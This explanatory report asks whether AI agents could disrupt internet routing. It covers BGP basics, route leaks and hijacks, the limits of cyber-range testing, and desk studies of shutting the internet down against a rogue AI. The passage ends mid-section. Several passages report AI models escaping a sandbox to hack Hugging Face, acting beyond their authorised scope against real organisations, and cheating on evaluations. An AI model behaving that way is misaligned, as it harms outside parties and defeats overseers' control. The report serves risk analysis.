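# Could an AI system disrupt internet routing? From sandbox results to real-world impact

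## How internet routing works and what disrupting it would mean

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (AI models that pursue long tasks by using software tools) might be capable of taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a botnet is a mass of compromised computers under common control). His warning made it urgent to know whether an AI system could knock out a large part of the internet for long enough to matter. Security professionals objected almost at once. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected several of their replies, including one that called the idea "far-fetched".

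Internet routing is a good test case for the question. Separately run networks use this shared system to find paths to one another, and a mistake in one network can spread to many others.

### Networks, prefixes and announcements

The internet consists of many networks with no central operator. Phone companies, cloud providers, universities, banks and government departments each run their own network, called an autonomous system, with their own equipment and rules. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft revision of the internet's routing standard, gives the classic definition of the term as a set of routers (machines that forward data towards its destination) under a single technical administration. The owner can run the inside however it likes, as long as other networks see one consistent picture of the destinations reachable through it.

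There are a lot of these networks, and most of them are small. Geoff Huston is chief scientist of APNIC, the body that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, and publishes a yearly census. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 networks in January 2026. Some 66,500 of them sit at the edge of the internet and connect only their own users and machines. The other 11,400 are transit networks, which also carry traffic between other networks. (The ISP Column (2025) has a higher count, 83,739 on an ordinary Thursday in May 2025, probably because some networks appear only under the newer addressing system, IPv6, which the first figure leaves out.)

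Networks announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. Routers keep track of about 1.05 million prefixes in IPv4, the older and still dominant address system. According to Huston, 84% of these contain between 256 and 1,024 addresses each. Amazon's main network alone announces about 155 million addresses, close to 5% of all announced IPv4 addresses.

Networks exchange this information using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A BGP announcement pairs a prefix with a path, the list of networks that data would cross to reach that prefix. Rekhter and colleagues call this pairing a route and assume that a router announces to its neighbours only the routes it uses itself. So each network learns routes to distant prefixes from its neighbours, which learned them from their own neighbours.

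Networks decide which routes to pass to each other based on who pays whom. Sriram and Montgomery (2025), in *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience*, a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, describe two basic relations. In a transit relation, a customer pays a provider to connect it to the whole internet. In a peer relation, two networks exchange traffic only for themselves and their own customers. As a rule of thumb, a network therefore passes its customers' routes to everyone, since customers pay to be reachable, but passes routes from a provider or a peer only to its customers. A customer that broke this rule would end up carrying other networks' traffic between two companies, each probably far bigger than itself.

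### One announcement from start to finish

In an invented example, Larkspur College has one prefix and buys its connection from a regional provider, Tidewater, which buys transit from a large carrier, Meridian. Meridian peers with Boreal, a carrier on another continent. A nurse at Hollin Clinic, one of Boreal's customers, wants to open a page on a Larkspur server.

Routers do nearly all the work before the nurse clicks. Larkspur's router announces the prefix to Tidewater, with a path one network long. Tidewater's router checks whether it already has a route to that prefix, finds none, stores the new one, and announces it onward with Tidewater's own number added to the path. Meridian's router does the same. Because Tidewater is a paying customer, Meridian announces the route to its peers as well, and Boreal now has a path of three networks: Meridian, Tidewater, Larkspur. Boreal learned the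 route from a peer, so it announces it only to its customers, such as Hollin.

Hollin, as it happens, has a second provider, Castell, which is itself a customer of Boreal. The route through Castell has one more network in it. Other things being equal, Hollin's router picks the shorter path and keeps the longer one in reserve. When the nurse finally clicks, each router along the way looks only at the destination address and hands the data to the next network in line. (The reply needs a route of its own, back to Hollin's prefix, which reached Larkspur by the same process in the other direction.)

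Now suppose a digger cuts Larkspur's cable. Tidewater's router sends its neighbours a withdrawal. Every router that receives one searches the other routes it has stored, as Huston describes, and announces the best one. If it has none, it passes the withdrawal on. Larkspur has only one provider, so no route remains, and the college is unreachable until someone repairs the cable. If the link between Boreal and Hollin had failed instead, Hollin's router would have switched to Castell automatically.

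Routing faults can last because BGP requires no periodic refresh. After an initial exchange, routers send updates only when something changes, so a wrong route, like a correct one, tends to stay in use until its sender withdraws it, the connection drops or the receiver starts to refuse it.

### Why networks mostly take their neighbours' word

Hollin's router had only the information about Larkspur that Boreal's router passed along. Sriram and Montgomery trace this to BGP's original design, which gave networks no way to check whether a distant network was authorized to announce an address block, whether a message was authentic and unaltered, or whether an announcement broke the business agreements between the networks that handled it.

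A router cannot check a suspicious announcement against a master copy of the routing table, because no master copy exists. Huston compared the tables of hundreds of networks and found no single authoritative view; the number of prefixes differed by around 50,000 from one vantage point to another. Some networks deliberately announce certain routes only to part of the internet, so two tables can differ without either being wrong.

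Strange-looking changes are also often correct. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 prefixes as part of a cleanup. The next day it was announcing 23, which together covered about 3.1 million addresses. A withdrawal message contains nothing to show whether the change is routine or disastrous, and an operator who refused every surprising change would soon lose contact with networks that were working properly.

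### Four ways routing goes wrong

A **route hijack** occurs when a network announces addresses or paths that it has no right to announce. If a fictional Quarry Telecom announced Larkspur's prefix as its own, networks to which Quarry appeared closer would send it Larkspur's traffic. Quarry might then lose the traffic, read it or answer it with an imitation of the college's site. Other networks might still reach the real Larkspur, so a hijack can cut off a destination for only part of the world. Sriram and Montgomery's definition also covers accidents, although the word "hijack" suggests a crime.

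In a **route leak**, a genuine route spreads further than it should. Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016) give the standard definition in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*, which is the propagation of announcements "beyond their intended scope". If Hollin Clinic passed the routes it had learned from Boreal to its other provider, Castell, and Castell accepted them, traffic between the two carriers would start to run through the clinic's connection. A big leak typically causes congestion, because the network in the middle can't carry the load and drops much of the traffic. Sriram and colleagues say that most leaks come from mistakes.

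A **configuration error** is a wrong setting that an operator has entered in a router. It can cause a hijack or a leak, or make a network withdraw its own routes, which leaves the network unreachable from the rest of the internet even though its machines are still running.

In a **router software failure**, the program that handles the announcements crashes or mishandles them, even if every setting is correct. Working links then stop carrying traffic, or the router keeps advertising what Huston calls "ghost" routes to places it can no longer reach.

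These four categories overlap. Hijack and leak describe what is wrong with an announcement, while configuration error and software failure describe the cause of a problem, so a single incident can be both a configuration error and a hijack. Journalists also use the terms loosely. *BGP Security Efforts Aim to Protect Key Internet Protocol* (Rubens, 2020) lists a 2018 theft under "malicious route leaks", although it was a hijack by the definitions above, since someone falsely announced Amazon addresses and users of a cryptocurrency site lost money.

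Routers handle a false announcement the same way whether it is malicious or accidental, so accidents are decent evidence of how far a given fault can spread. They are much weaker evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to cause one deliberately, because the engineers who cause accidents already have legitimate control of the router.

Physical damage is a different problem from a routing failure, although both show up in the same data. When a fire broke out in a Cairo telecommunications exchange in July 2025, the routes of four Egyptian networks showed an anomaly. People lost service because of the fire, and BGP works as intended when it withdraws routes to places that are unreachable.

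### Filters, signed records and monitors

Operators have added checks around the original protocol. The oldest is filtering, in which a network decides in advance which announcements to expect from each neighbour and rejects the rest, so that one network's mistake does not spread through its neighbours. Route origin validation checks only whether the network claiming to be the source of a prefix is authorised by the holder of those addresses. It relies on signed records in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) lists these records, and validation against them, as current best practice.

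Public route monitors collect announcements from many networks and publish them, but don't block any. An operator in Lagos can use them to see how a prefix looks from Tokyo. Huston relies on RouteViews, a University of Oregon project with an archive going back to 1997, and the Routing Information Service of RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East. Together they receive routes over 777 separate connections, which is a large but partial sample of a system with tens of thousands of networks.

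### How far and for how long

The severity of an internet disruption depends on its reach, the share of networks or users affected, and its duration, the time until service returns. In the least severe case, one network is unreachable for minutes. In a moderate case, a country loses most of its service for hours. In the most severe case, most of the internet is down for days.

Events near the bottom of the scale are routine. Sriram and colleagues noted in 2016 that some kinds of leak happened several times a week, and that the networks responsible typically withdrew the routes quickly. Events in the middle are rarer. Sriram and Montgomery mention a leak in 2012 that took out internet service across Australia, and another in 2018 that made Google's services unavailable for over an hour. So the claim that an AI system "could disrupt routing" is close to trivial if it refers to the bottom of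 the scale, since a typing error can do that, but extraordinary if it refers to the top. Most of the disagreement is about the middle, and people who argue about it don't always say which part they mean.

Reach and duration can also vary independently. A fault can affect thousands of networks for ten minutes or one hospital for a week, and it isn't obvious which is worse. A fault that spreads automatically may still be easy to reverse if its cause is a single announcement that someone can withdraw. Outages that last days, at the top of the scale, would seem to require something more, such as a cause that keeps recurring or harm to the equipment and staff needed for repairs.

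Reach is ambiguous because networks are so unequal. A fault that hit a thousand edge networks might inconvenience fewer people than one that hit Amazon's. Large services now place copies of their content inside or next to the networks that serve homes and phones, and Huston describes the long-distance transit part of the internet as "just not so critical" for delivering them. If he is right, a serious fault among transit networks might leave much everyday use intact while disrupting traffic that has to cross the world. A count of affected routes would then overstate the harm to users. But this arrangement also makes users more dependent on a few large providers, and a fault inside one of those could do more harm than the count suggests.

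### Routing, botnets and "taking over"

Three claims tend to run together in this debate, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Disrupting routing means that data no longer finds its way between networks. Nobody need have broken into a single computer for that to happen.

A botnet is a group of many computers under one owner's control. The owner can make the machines send traffic all at once and overwhelm a target. The Mirai attacks, which Sriram and Montgomery cite, did this with huge numbers of compromised household and office devices. The routes to the target can be correct throughout. A botnet needs working routes because its controller has to reach the machines and the machines have to reach the victim, so anyone who wanted to keep a "persistent" botnet would have some reason to leave routing alone. Amodei's warning concerns this kind of control over computers,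 not the disruption of routing.

There is some confusion about what the botnet would consist of. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) explains Amodei's word as a network of AI bots linked by malware. Ordinarily, a botnet is made of compromised computers, none of which has to run an AI model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out to Sabin that a traditional botnet costs its owner little to keep running, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power for as long as it operates. A third possibility is an AI system that builds an ordinary botnet, which would require models and computing power at the start but less of both later.

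"Taking over the internet" is the vaguest of these claims. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, told Sabin that the internet runs across disparate networks and technologies, which makes a singular takeover hard to picture, and that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. Taken literally, it would mean controlling the routers of tens of thousands of organisations that share no owner and no common set of passwords. Ortutay writes instead that a takeover could involve attacks on electrical grids, water, transport and banks. An attacker might reach those targets over the internet and damage them while the internet itself worked normally. Ortutay also recalls the worldwide outage of 2024, which involved no fault in routing. One security company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals because so many organisations depended on the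 same product.

### Agents, sandboxes and ranges

Most of the evidence about what AI systems can do to networks comes from tests, which use some specialized terms. One is "AI agent", which means an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, the text window through which an administrator controls a computer. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes agents more simply as chatbots that can take their own actions inside digital systems. An agent with the right access can change a router's settings, which a model that only answers questions cannot do.

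A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people, and now AI agents, practise attack and defence. Its builders choose what it contains, from a few office machines to a whole imitation company, and whether to include an active defender, a person or program that watches for intruders and responds. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from outside systems. The two are often used together, with the range providing the targets and the sandbox containing the attack. But containment can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of the sandbox in which the company was testing them, reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

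## The steps between a sandbox result and a real outage

An AI agent that gets out of a sandbox, or through a simulated company network, has shown that it can hack, but that alone is weak evidence that it could cause a large outage. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that risk also depends on how often people use an ability and how much harm results. One of their examples was phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords or money. Writing the emails was probably never the hard part. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could write them cheaply, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses.

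With routing, the hard part could lie in any of five places. For an AI system to cause a large outage:

1. The system has to have the skill to work out what would disrupt routing and to carry it out.
2. It needs access to something that can affect routing, such as a network's routers or the account of a person who manages them.
3. The effect has to spread beyond the first network.
4. There have to be enough agents, computing power and attempts. This is deployment scale.
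5. The effect has to outlast detection and repair.

Something must also set the system going, whether an instruction, a goal or a blunder.

### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose an AI agent understands routers better than anyone on the staff of Tidewater, the invented regional provider that connects Larkspur College. If the agent has no way into a Tidewater machine, nothing happens. A Tidewater trainee who has every password and little idea what the settings do might break something, but probably not much, and not on purpose.

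Skill and access can partly substitute for each other. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that insiders can do a lot of damage with less technical ability because they already have access. By the same logic, an AI system needs far less skill if an operator has given it control of the routers than if it starts outside the network.

A false route can fail to spread even when an AI system has the skill and access to announce it. If Tidewater announces a false route and its provider, Meridian, filters what it accepts from customers, the route won't spread through Meridian. Tidewater's own customers may have disrupted service for a few hours, which is still near the bottom of the scale of reach and duration.

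The scale condition is not met when each attempt is unlikely to succeed and the agents can make only a few, or when an outage would require disrupting many networks at once and the agents can handle only a handful. In some cases, scale is the least important condition. The leak that took out internet service across Australia in 2012 did not require action at scale. Scale matters most to an attacker who starts outside and has to keep looking for a way in.

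Attempts are getting cheaper and more common. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 for an OpenAI model to get through a hardened, simulated company network. A criminal group could afford the $168,000 that a thousand attempts would cost, although a simulated company is not a telecoms carrier. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software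 combined with cheap, capable models, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This suggests the attacks are mostly against organisations that neglect the basics, so they may be a poor guide to how a large carrier would fare.

Finally, even if every earlier step succeeds, the outage can end in ten minutes if an engineer notices the bad route and removes it. Lohn points out that an attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed many times if defenders keep finding and removing them.

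### What a closed test can settle

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test that produced it. Parking perfectly between cones in an empty yard is evidence that a student can steer, but weaker evidence that they can drive in traffic.

Closed tests are best at measuring skill. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in every completed run the two models got through the institute's hardest cyber range, which had no deliberately planted way in. The lack of a planted way in matters because real attackers don't know whether a given machine has a weakness, and may spend most of their effort finding out. *PACEbench* (2025), a set of hacking tests for AI agents, was a response to what its designers call the "assumption of guilt", the habit of pointing an agent at a machine that the testers know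 to be vulnerable.

Cyber ranges usually don't test whether an attacker can get into a network. In a 2026 comparison of freely downloadable models with the leading closed ones, AISI explained that its ranges begin at the point of initial access. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so whether an attacker could get access to the models' capabilities is a separate question. For one step of a cyberattack, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) separates the probability that an attacker can obtain the capability from the probability that an attacker who has it will succeed. A test without safeguards provides evidence only about the second probability.

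A closed test does not measure how far a routing disruption would spread, because a sandbox is designed to prevent spread. Testers could build a miniature internet inside the sandbox, but the result would depend on how faithfully they copied the real internet's filters and business relationships.

Sandbox results don't show how long an outage would last, mostly because nobody is fighting back. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy either. Adding defenders can change the results a great deal. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, and with defenders present the attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario.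 Staying unnoticed also seems to be a separate skill from breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, scored the model at 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion.

Tests can overstate or understate what an AI system could do in the real world. AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. But evaluators also normally cap how much computing power an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the cap changed the measured capability. Real organisations can also be less well defended than a hardened test range. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during evaluations in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, Martin reported in September.

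A better way to check whether sandbox results apply outside the sandbox is to test the models on real systems, with permission. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one such exercise, in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search their own published code for weaknesses. The exercise produced 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model usage. Staff already knew about some of the others and had safeguards that made them harmless. In one case an agent lowered its rating of a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism existed. A weakness that looks serious in code may therefore be harmless in a working system, and a simulated network has only the backups its builders included. The exercise only looked for flaws in code, though, so routing would need a separate one.

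### Misuse, accident and unsanctioned action

An outage doesn't always require a motive, because an AI system could cause one by mistake. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes mistakes from misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a user tells an AI system to cause harm. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. In misalignment, it does something that it knows its developer did not intend. A fourth area covers harms that arise from many agents interacting, with no single one at fault. The areas overlap, and the paper does not present them as a complete list.

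In cases of misuse, a person supplies the motive and perhaps also the money and passwords. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change the basic goals of hostile actors but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate at larger scale. The main concern is therefore people who already want a large outage but can't cause one. Lohn's survey of attackers suggests who they might be. States have the skill but risk retaliation. Criminals mostly want money, and it is hard to collect a ransom from a victim who is offline. Cyberterrorists want disruption for its own sake but have historically had little technical ability, so an AI system that supplied the skill would make the most difference to them.

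An AI system needs no motive to disrupt routing by accident. If a network operator lets it manage routers, it already has the access it needs, and it can cause a fault by entering one wrong setting. The remaining uncertainty is whether the fault would spread and how long it would last. Repair should be easier than after an attack, because nobody is trying to keep the fault going. The DeepMind paper argues that severe harm from AI mistakes is significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. That is only mildly reassuring for routing, since human mistakes already cause most route leaks.

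In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Some critics objected to the word "rogue", arguing that testers had given the models a hacking goal and should not be surprised that they hacked things to reach it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, disagreed after AISI published some of the instructions. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he said it was fair to say that the models had acted "beyond their authorized scope".

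Both sides may be right, but the distinction matters less for routing than it seems to, because an agent could cause an outage without intending one. While doing an ordinary task, it could ignore a limit on how to do it and break something. A deliberate outage is harder to explain, since an agent run from a distant data centre needs working routes as much as a botnet does.

### A thousand attempts

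Arguments about swarms of agents usually depend on scale. Simple arithmetic, using invented numbers, shows why scale matters and why it is easy to overrate.

Suppose each attempt to cause some harmful effect succeeds with probability 0.001, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. Each attempt fails with probability 0.999, so *n* attempts all fail with probability 0.999^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

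1 − 0.999^*n*.

For 1,000 attempts this comes to about 63%, even though success on any single attempt is very unlikely. Lohn lists this among the attacker's natural advantages, since many attackers can fail repeatedly while losing little, and they need only one success.

Now let the defenders notice what is going on and stop the series after 50 attempts. The chance of at least one success drops to about 5%. Repetition itself helps them here, because every further attempt is, as Lohn also notes, another chance for defenders to discover the attacker and trace the activity to its source. Suppose each attempt carries a 2% risk of discovery that ends the whole campaign. The chance of succeeding before discovery is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.02), again about 5%, and it stays there even if the attacker can afford a million attempts. Extra computing power buys nothing once discovery is what ends the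 campaign. (This assumes that the attempts share tools or infrastructure, so that finding one exposes the rest. A thousand unconnected attackers would be much harder to stop.)

In the third case, the attempts share a barrier. For example, all 1,000 might depend on the same software flaw, which has a 0.001 chance of existing. Every attempt works if the flaw exists and fails if it doesn't, so the chance of at least one success is 0.1%, the same as for a single attempt.

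A flaw shared by every target makes a small outage less likely, but it may make a large one more likely. Suppose a serious disruption takes at least ten successes out of 1,000 attempts, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten or more successes is about one in nine million. If they all depend on the same flaw, the chance is one in a thousand, because they all succeed or fail together. Lohn describes two ways this can happen: many systems can contain copies of the same weakness, or many can rely on one component that fails. A network engineer concerned about the largest outages should probably worry more about what networks have in common than about how many agents are attacking them.

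### Why multiplied guesses can mislead

Putting a probability on each of the five conditions and multiplying them would give only a rough estimate of the risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did a careful version of this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that all the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from each success. Human experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success, which suggests that the scale of attacks may be harder to estimate than attackers' abilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their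 exact figures for decisions.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions can make the risk look much smaller than it is, because the conditions may depend on the same underlying facts. Suppose a forecaster gives each condition a 50% chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But the 50% might reflect doubt about whether AI systems are highly capable and defences are poor. Suppose each condition has a 90% chance of holding if so and a 10% chance if not, and the forecaster considers the two cases equally likely. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5, or about 30%, nearly ten times the first estimate.

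Each probability in the chain should assume that the earlier conditions have been met, because the conditions are not independent. An agent good enough to get into a carrier's network is presumably also better than average at staying there. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their models, which treat each step as a plain success or failure. The models therefore don't distinguish a clean break-in from a clumsy one that makes the next step harder.

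Their models also include only one path through each attack. If an outage could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the total chance is close to 10%, but an analyst who examined only one would report 1%. The estimate also depends on how many steps the attack is divided into. Someone who would give "gets access" a 70% chance might, if asked to split it into four stages, give each a cautious 80%, and these multiply to 41%.

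The estimates can also be too high, because the same models leave out most of what defenders would do in response to AI-equipped attackers, on the assumption that attackers will adopt the technology faster. Murray and colleagues publish the numbers anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. People who ask forecasters of an internet takeover to spell out the steps want much the same thing.

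Average damage per attack is hard to estimate because the damage probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes account for a large share of the expected harm, and experts find such extremes hard to estimate by intuition. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers might prefer the probability that harm exceeds a set amount. For routing, that could be, for example, the chance of an outage that affects more than half a country's users for more than a day.

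## What models and desk studies of the routing system show

Researchers can't responsibly cause a large routing fault on the live internet to see how far it would spread, so some have taken maps of the links between networks and estimated what would happen if parts of a map disappeared. Others have asked what a person would need to switch the internet off. Two of the results seem to conflict. A team at Lancaster University concluded in 2016 that global disruption should be considered possible, while an analyst at the research institute RAND found in 2025 that even the US government would struggle to cause it.

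### Removing carriers from a map

*It Bends but Would it Break?*, by Frey, Elkhatib and colleagues at Lancaster, maps part of Europe's routing system using routes from five public monitors, or collectors, at European exchange points (sites where many networks connect). Each collector's data covered about 51,000 networks, nearly the whole internet of July 2015. The team kept only the first link of each recorded path, because later links might lie on another continent. This left five overlapping maps of 25,000 to 39,000 networks each. All five had much the same shape. The 40 best-connected networks, roughly one in a thousand, had more than half of the links, and most of the others had only a couple.

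The researchers then deleted the largest transit networks one at a time and estimated how much traffic would shift to the rest. Traffic volumes are mostly private, so the researchers counted every link as carrying one unit. When a network disappears, each of its neighbours spreads the lost unit evenly over its remaining links. Suppose that Tidewater, the invented regional provider, bought transit from two other carriers besides Meridian. If Meridian vanished, Tidewater would shift half a unit onto each of the other two. If a carrier that normally handled 4,000 units picked up 400 more from many hundreds of networks like Tidewater, its traffic would rise by 10%.

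The load on a surviving core carrier rose by 3 to 4% on average, and by at most 20% in any of the five maps. In the map that Frey and colleagues describe most fully, the worst single loss disconnected about 1,200 of some 36,600 networks. They infer that losing one transit network would probably not start a cascade, in which each overloaded network fails and overloads the next.

That seems reasonable, but the simulation could not have produced a cascade even if one were likely, because it gave the networks no capacity limits. Whether a 20% surge is harmless depends on how much room carriers keep spare, and outsiders don't know that either. Counting every link as one unit also puts a college's connection on a par with a trunk between continents. (The team did check one of its shortcuts. Sending each neighbour's traffic down a single surviving link, chosen at random, changed the results by less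 than 0.1%.)

Frey and colleagues did not simulate several carriers failing together. They call this range a "grey area" and reason that a handful of well-aimed attacks might shift more traffic than the remaining networks could carry. They therefore conclude that global disruption is "to be considered possible", meaning that they couldn't rule it out with the data they had. In the same paper, they write that global blackouts "seem unlikely".

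Their estimates had also changed considerably in a short time. *Resilience of the Internet*, a 2015 conference poster by Frey, Rashid and colleagues from the same project, had reported many surges above 10% and some of up to 50%. The two estimates are so far apart that neither can be trusted to much better than an order of magnitude, which is all the team claimed for them. The poster also drew on interviews with network operators, who all agreed that their own systems contained grey areas, with unexpected behaviour and hidden dependencies. If the engineers who run a network can't fully predict its behaviour, an outsider with a map of its links will predict it less accurately.

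In the later paper's simulations, splitting each core carrier in two cut the average surge by 57% and the largest by 72%. Giving every network outside the core one more link to it left the average unchanged and cut the largest by 19%, but it also ensured that no network lost its only connection. So in this model the size of the surge depends mostly on how big the biggest carriers are. Those carriers may have become less important since 2015, if Huston is right that long-distance transit now matters less.

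### Could the United States switch the internet off?

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, started from a person who wants the outage. In his scenario an AI system has escaped human control, copied itself around the world and become a catastrophic threat, and the US government wants to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. He considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach. A shutdown of the internet is one of them. (The others are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.)

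Vermeer looks at three routes to a shutdown and finds what he calls "formidable technical and logistical barriers".

The main barrier to disrupting routing is that nobody is in charge of it. The government would need to control most of the world's largest carriers at once, and many of them are foreign companies. Networks also set their own policies, so a coordinated change would be hard to carry out even among carriers that cooperated. Monitoring systems would detect a disturbance of that size and would probably trigger automatic reversals or filtering.

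The domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses, is run by fewer organisations at the top level. Twelve operate its highest-level servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other machines all over the world keep copies of the records, so many lookups would still work for a time if those servers failed, and software that already has an address doesn't need to look it up.

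The remaining option is to disconnect the equipment physically. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned, in addition to satellites and large companies' private links. Thousands of people would have to pull cables at hundreds of sites. He considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help.

His verdict on routing and domain names is milder. He writes that both approaches may be feasible, at least temporarily, if the government somehow obtained the control they require. Of the five conditions, he sees access as the main obstacle. He has few doubts about the damage someone with that much access could do.

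### How much of the RAND result carries over

Vermeer counts a shutdown as successful only if it stops a very capable AI system from communicating. He doubts each method partly because such a system might build its own paths through lesser networks or manage without domain names. A hospital or a bank could do neither, so a shutdown that failed by his standard might still be a disaster for everyone other than the AI system.

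Vermeer also considers only global measures, because cutting off one country for an afternoon would be useless against an AI system with copies on every continent. The paper therefore doesn't estimate how hard it would be to cause a local outage. He does say that removing some physical connections could badly disrupt traffic and perhaps isolate whole regions, long before a complete shutdown. So his finding does not rule out a regional outage lasting some hours.

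The number of parties makes a planned shutdown hard, because each one has to be persuaded, forced or hacked. It gives much less protection against a fault that spreads by itself, such as the Australian leak of 2012, which networks passed on without any agreement among them.

Some barriers to a deliberate shutdown apply only to governments. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting off its electricity. They found that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. Some of the reasons were practical, such as the difficulty of locating the system and the backup power at data centres, but others were legal and institutional. An intruder wouldn't wait for legal authority, but it can't order a carrier to act, and it has to stay hidden while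 gaining the control that a government could demand openly.

Redundancy and decentralized control would hinder anyone trying to take down most of the internet, whatever their legal position. Vermeer's paper is therefore good evidence that an outage on that scale would not be easy to cause, but it has little bearing on medium-sized outages.

### Links that are missing from the map

Every map of the routing system is incomplete, which tends to make disruption look worse than it would be. Public monitors record only the routes that reach them, and some kinds of link rarely show up. *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024) simulated an internet of 600 networks, with all links known, to see which ones monitors would miss. Links between peers were harder to observe than links between customers and providers, because a network generally passes a peer's routes only to its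 own customers, so a monitor elsewhere doesn't receive them.

Frey and colleagues expected several of Europe's biggest national carriers to rank high in their data, but those carriers were missing from the top of the list. The collectors depend on volunteers, which makes the volunteers look more important than they are. The collectors also sit at public exchange points, so they miss private connections between companies. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) describes a project to gather traffic data from exchange points worldwide, and its figures also exclude private connections.

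Some of the 1,200 networks that lost all connection in the Lancaster simulation probably had another provider that the collector couldn't see, and might have stayed online through it. Unseen links would also take some of the displaced traffic, so the simulated surges on the visible carriers may be too high.

A visible link can cause the opposite error if the networks it connects would refuse to use it. Meridian and Boreal, the invented carriers, are peers. If Boreal lost its connection to a third carrier, Meridian would not normally carry Boreal's traffic to that carrier for free, even though the map shows a link between Meridian and Boreal. Routing policies like this are private, so Frey and colleagues had to assume that a neighbour of the failed network could use all of its remaining links equally. A model that lets traffic use every surviving link will find detours that don't exist in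 practice and will understate the disruption.

### When live networks depart from the textbook

A modeller who can't see private policies might fall back on the published standard, but large networks don't always follow it. Cloudflare's July 2026 measurement, *BGP ORIGIN attribute manipulation and its impact on the Internet*, shows how far practice can depart from the standard. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites from its own network, studied a label that records how a route first entered BGP. Under the standard, no network after the first should change this label. Routers use it to break ties after comparing their own preferences and the length of the path.

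The engineers announced test prefixes with different versions of the label and checked which versions arrived at public monitors and at Cloudflare's own routers. On about 70% of the distinct IPv4 paths and 67% of the distinct IPv6 paths, some network along the way had rewritten the label.

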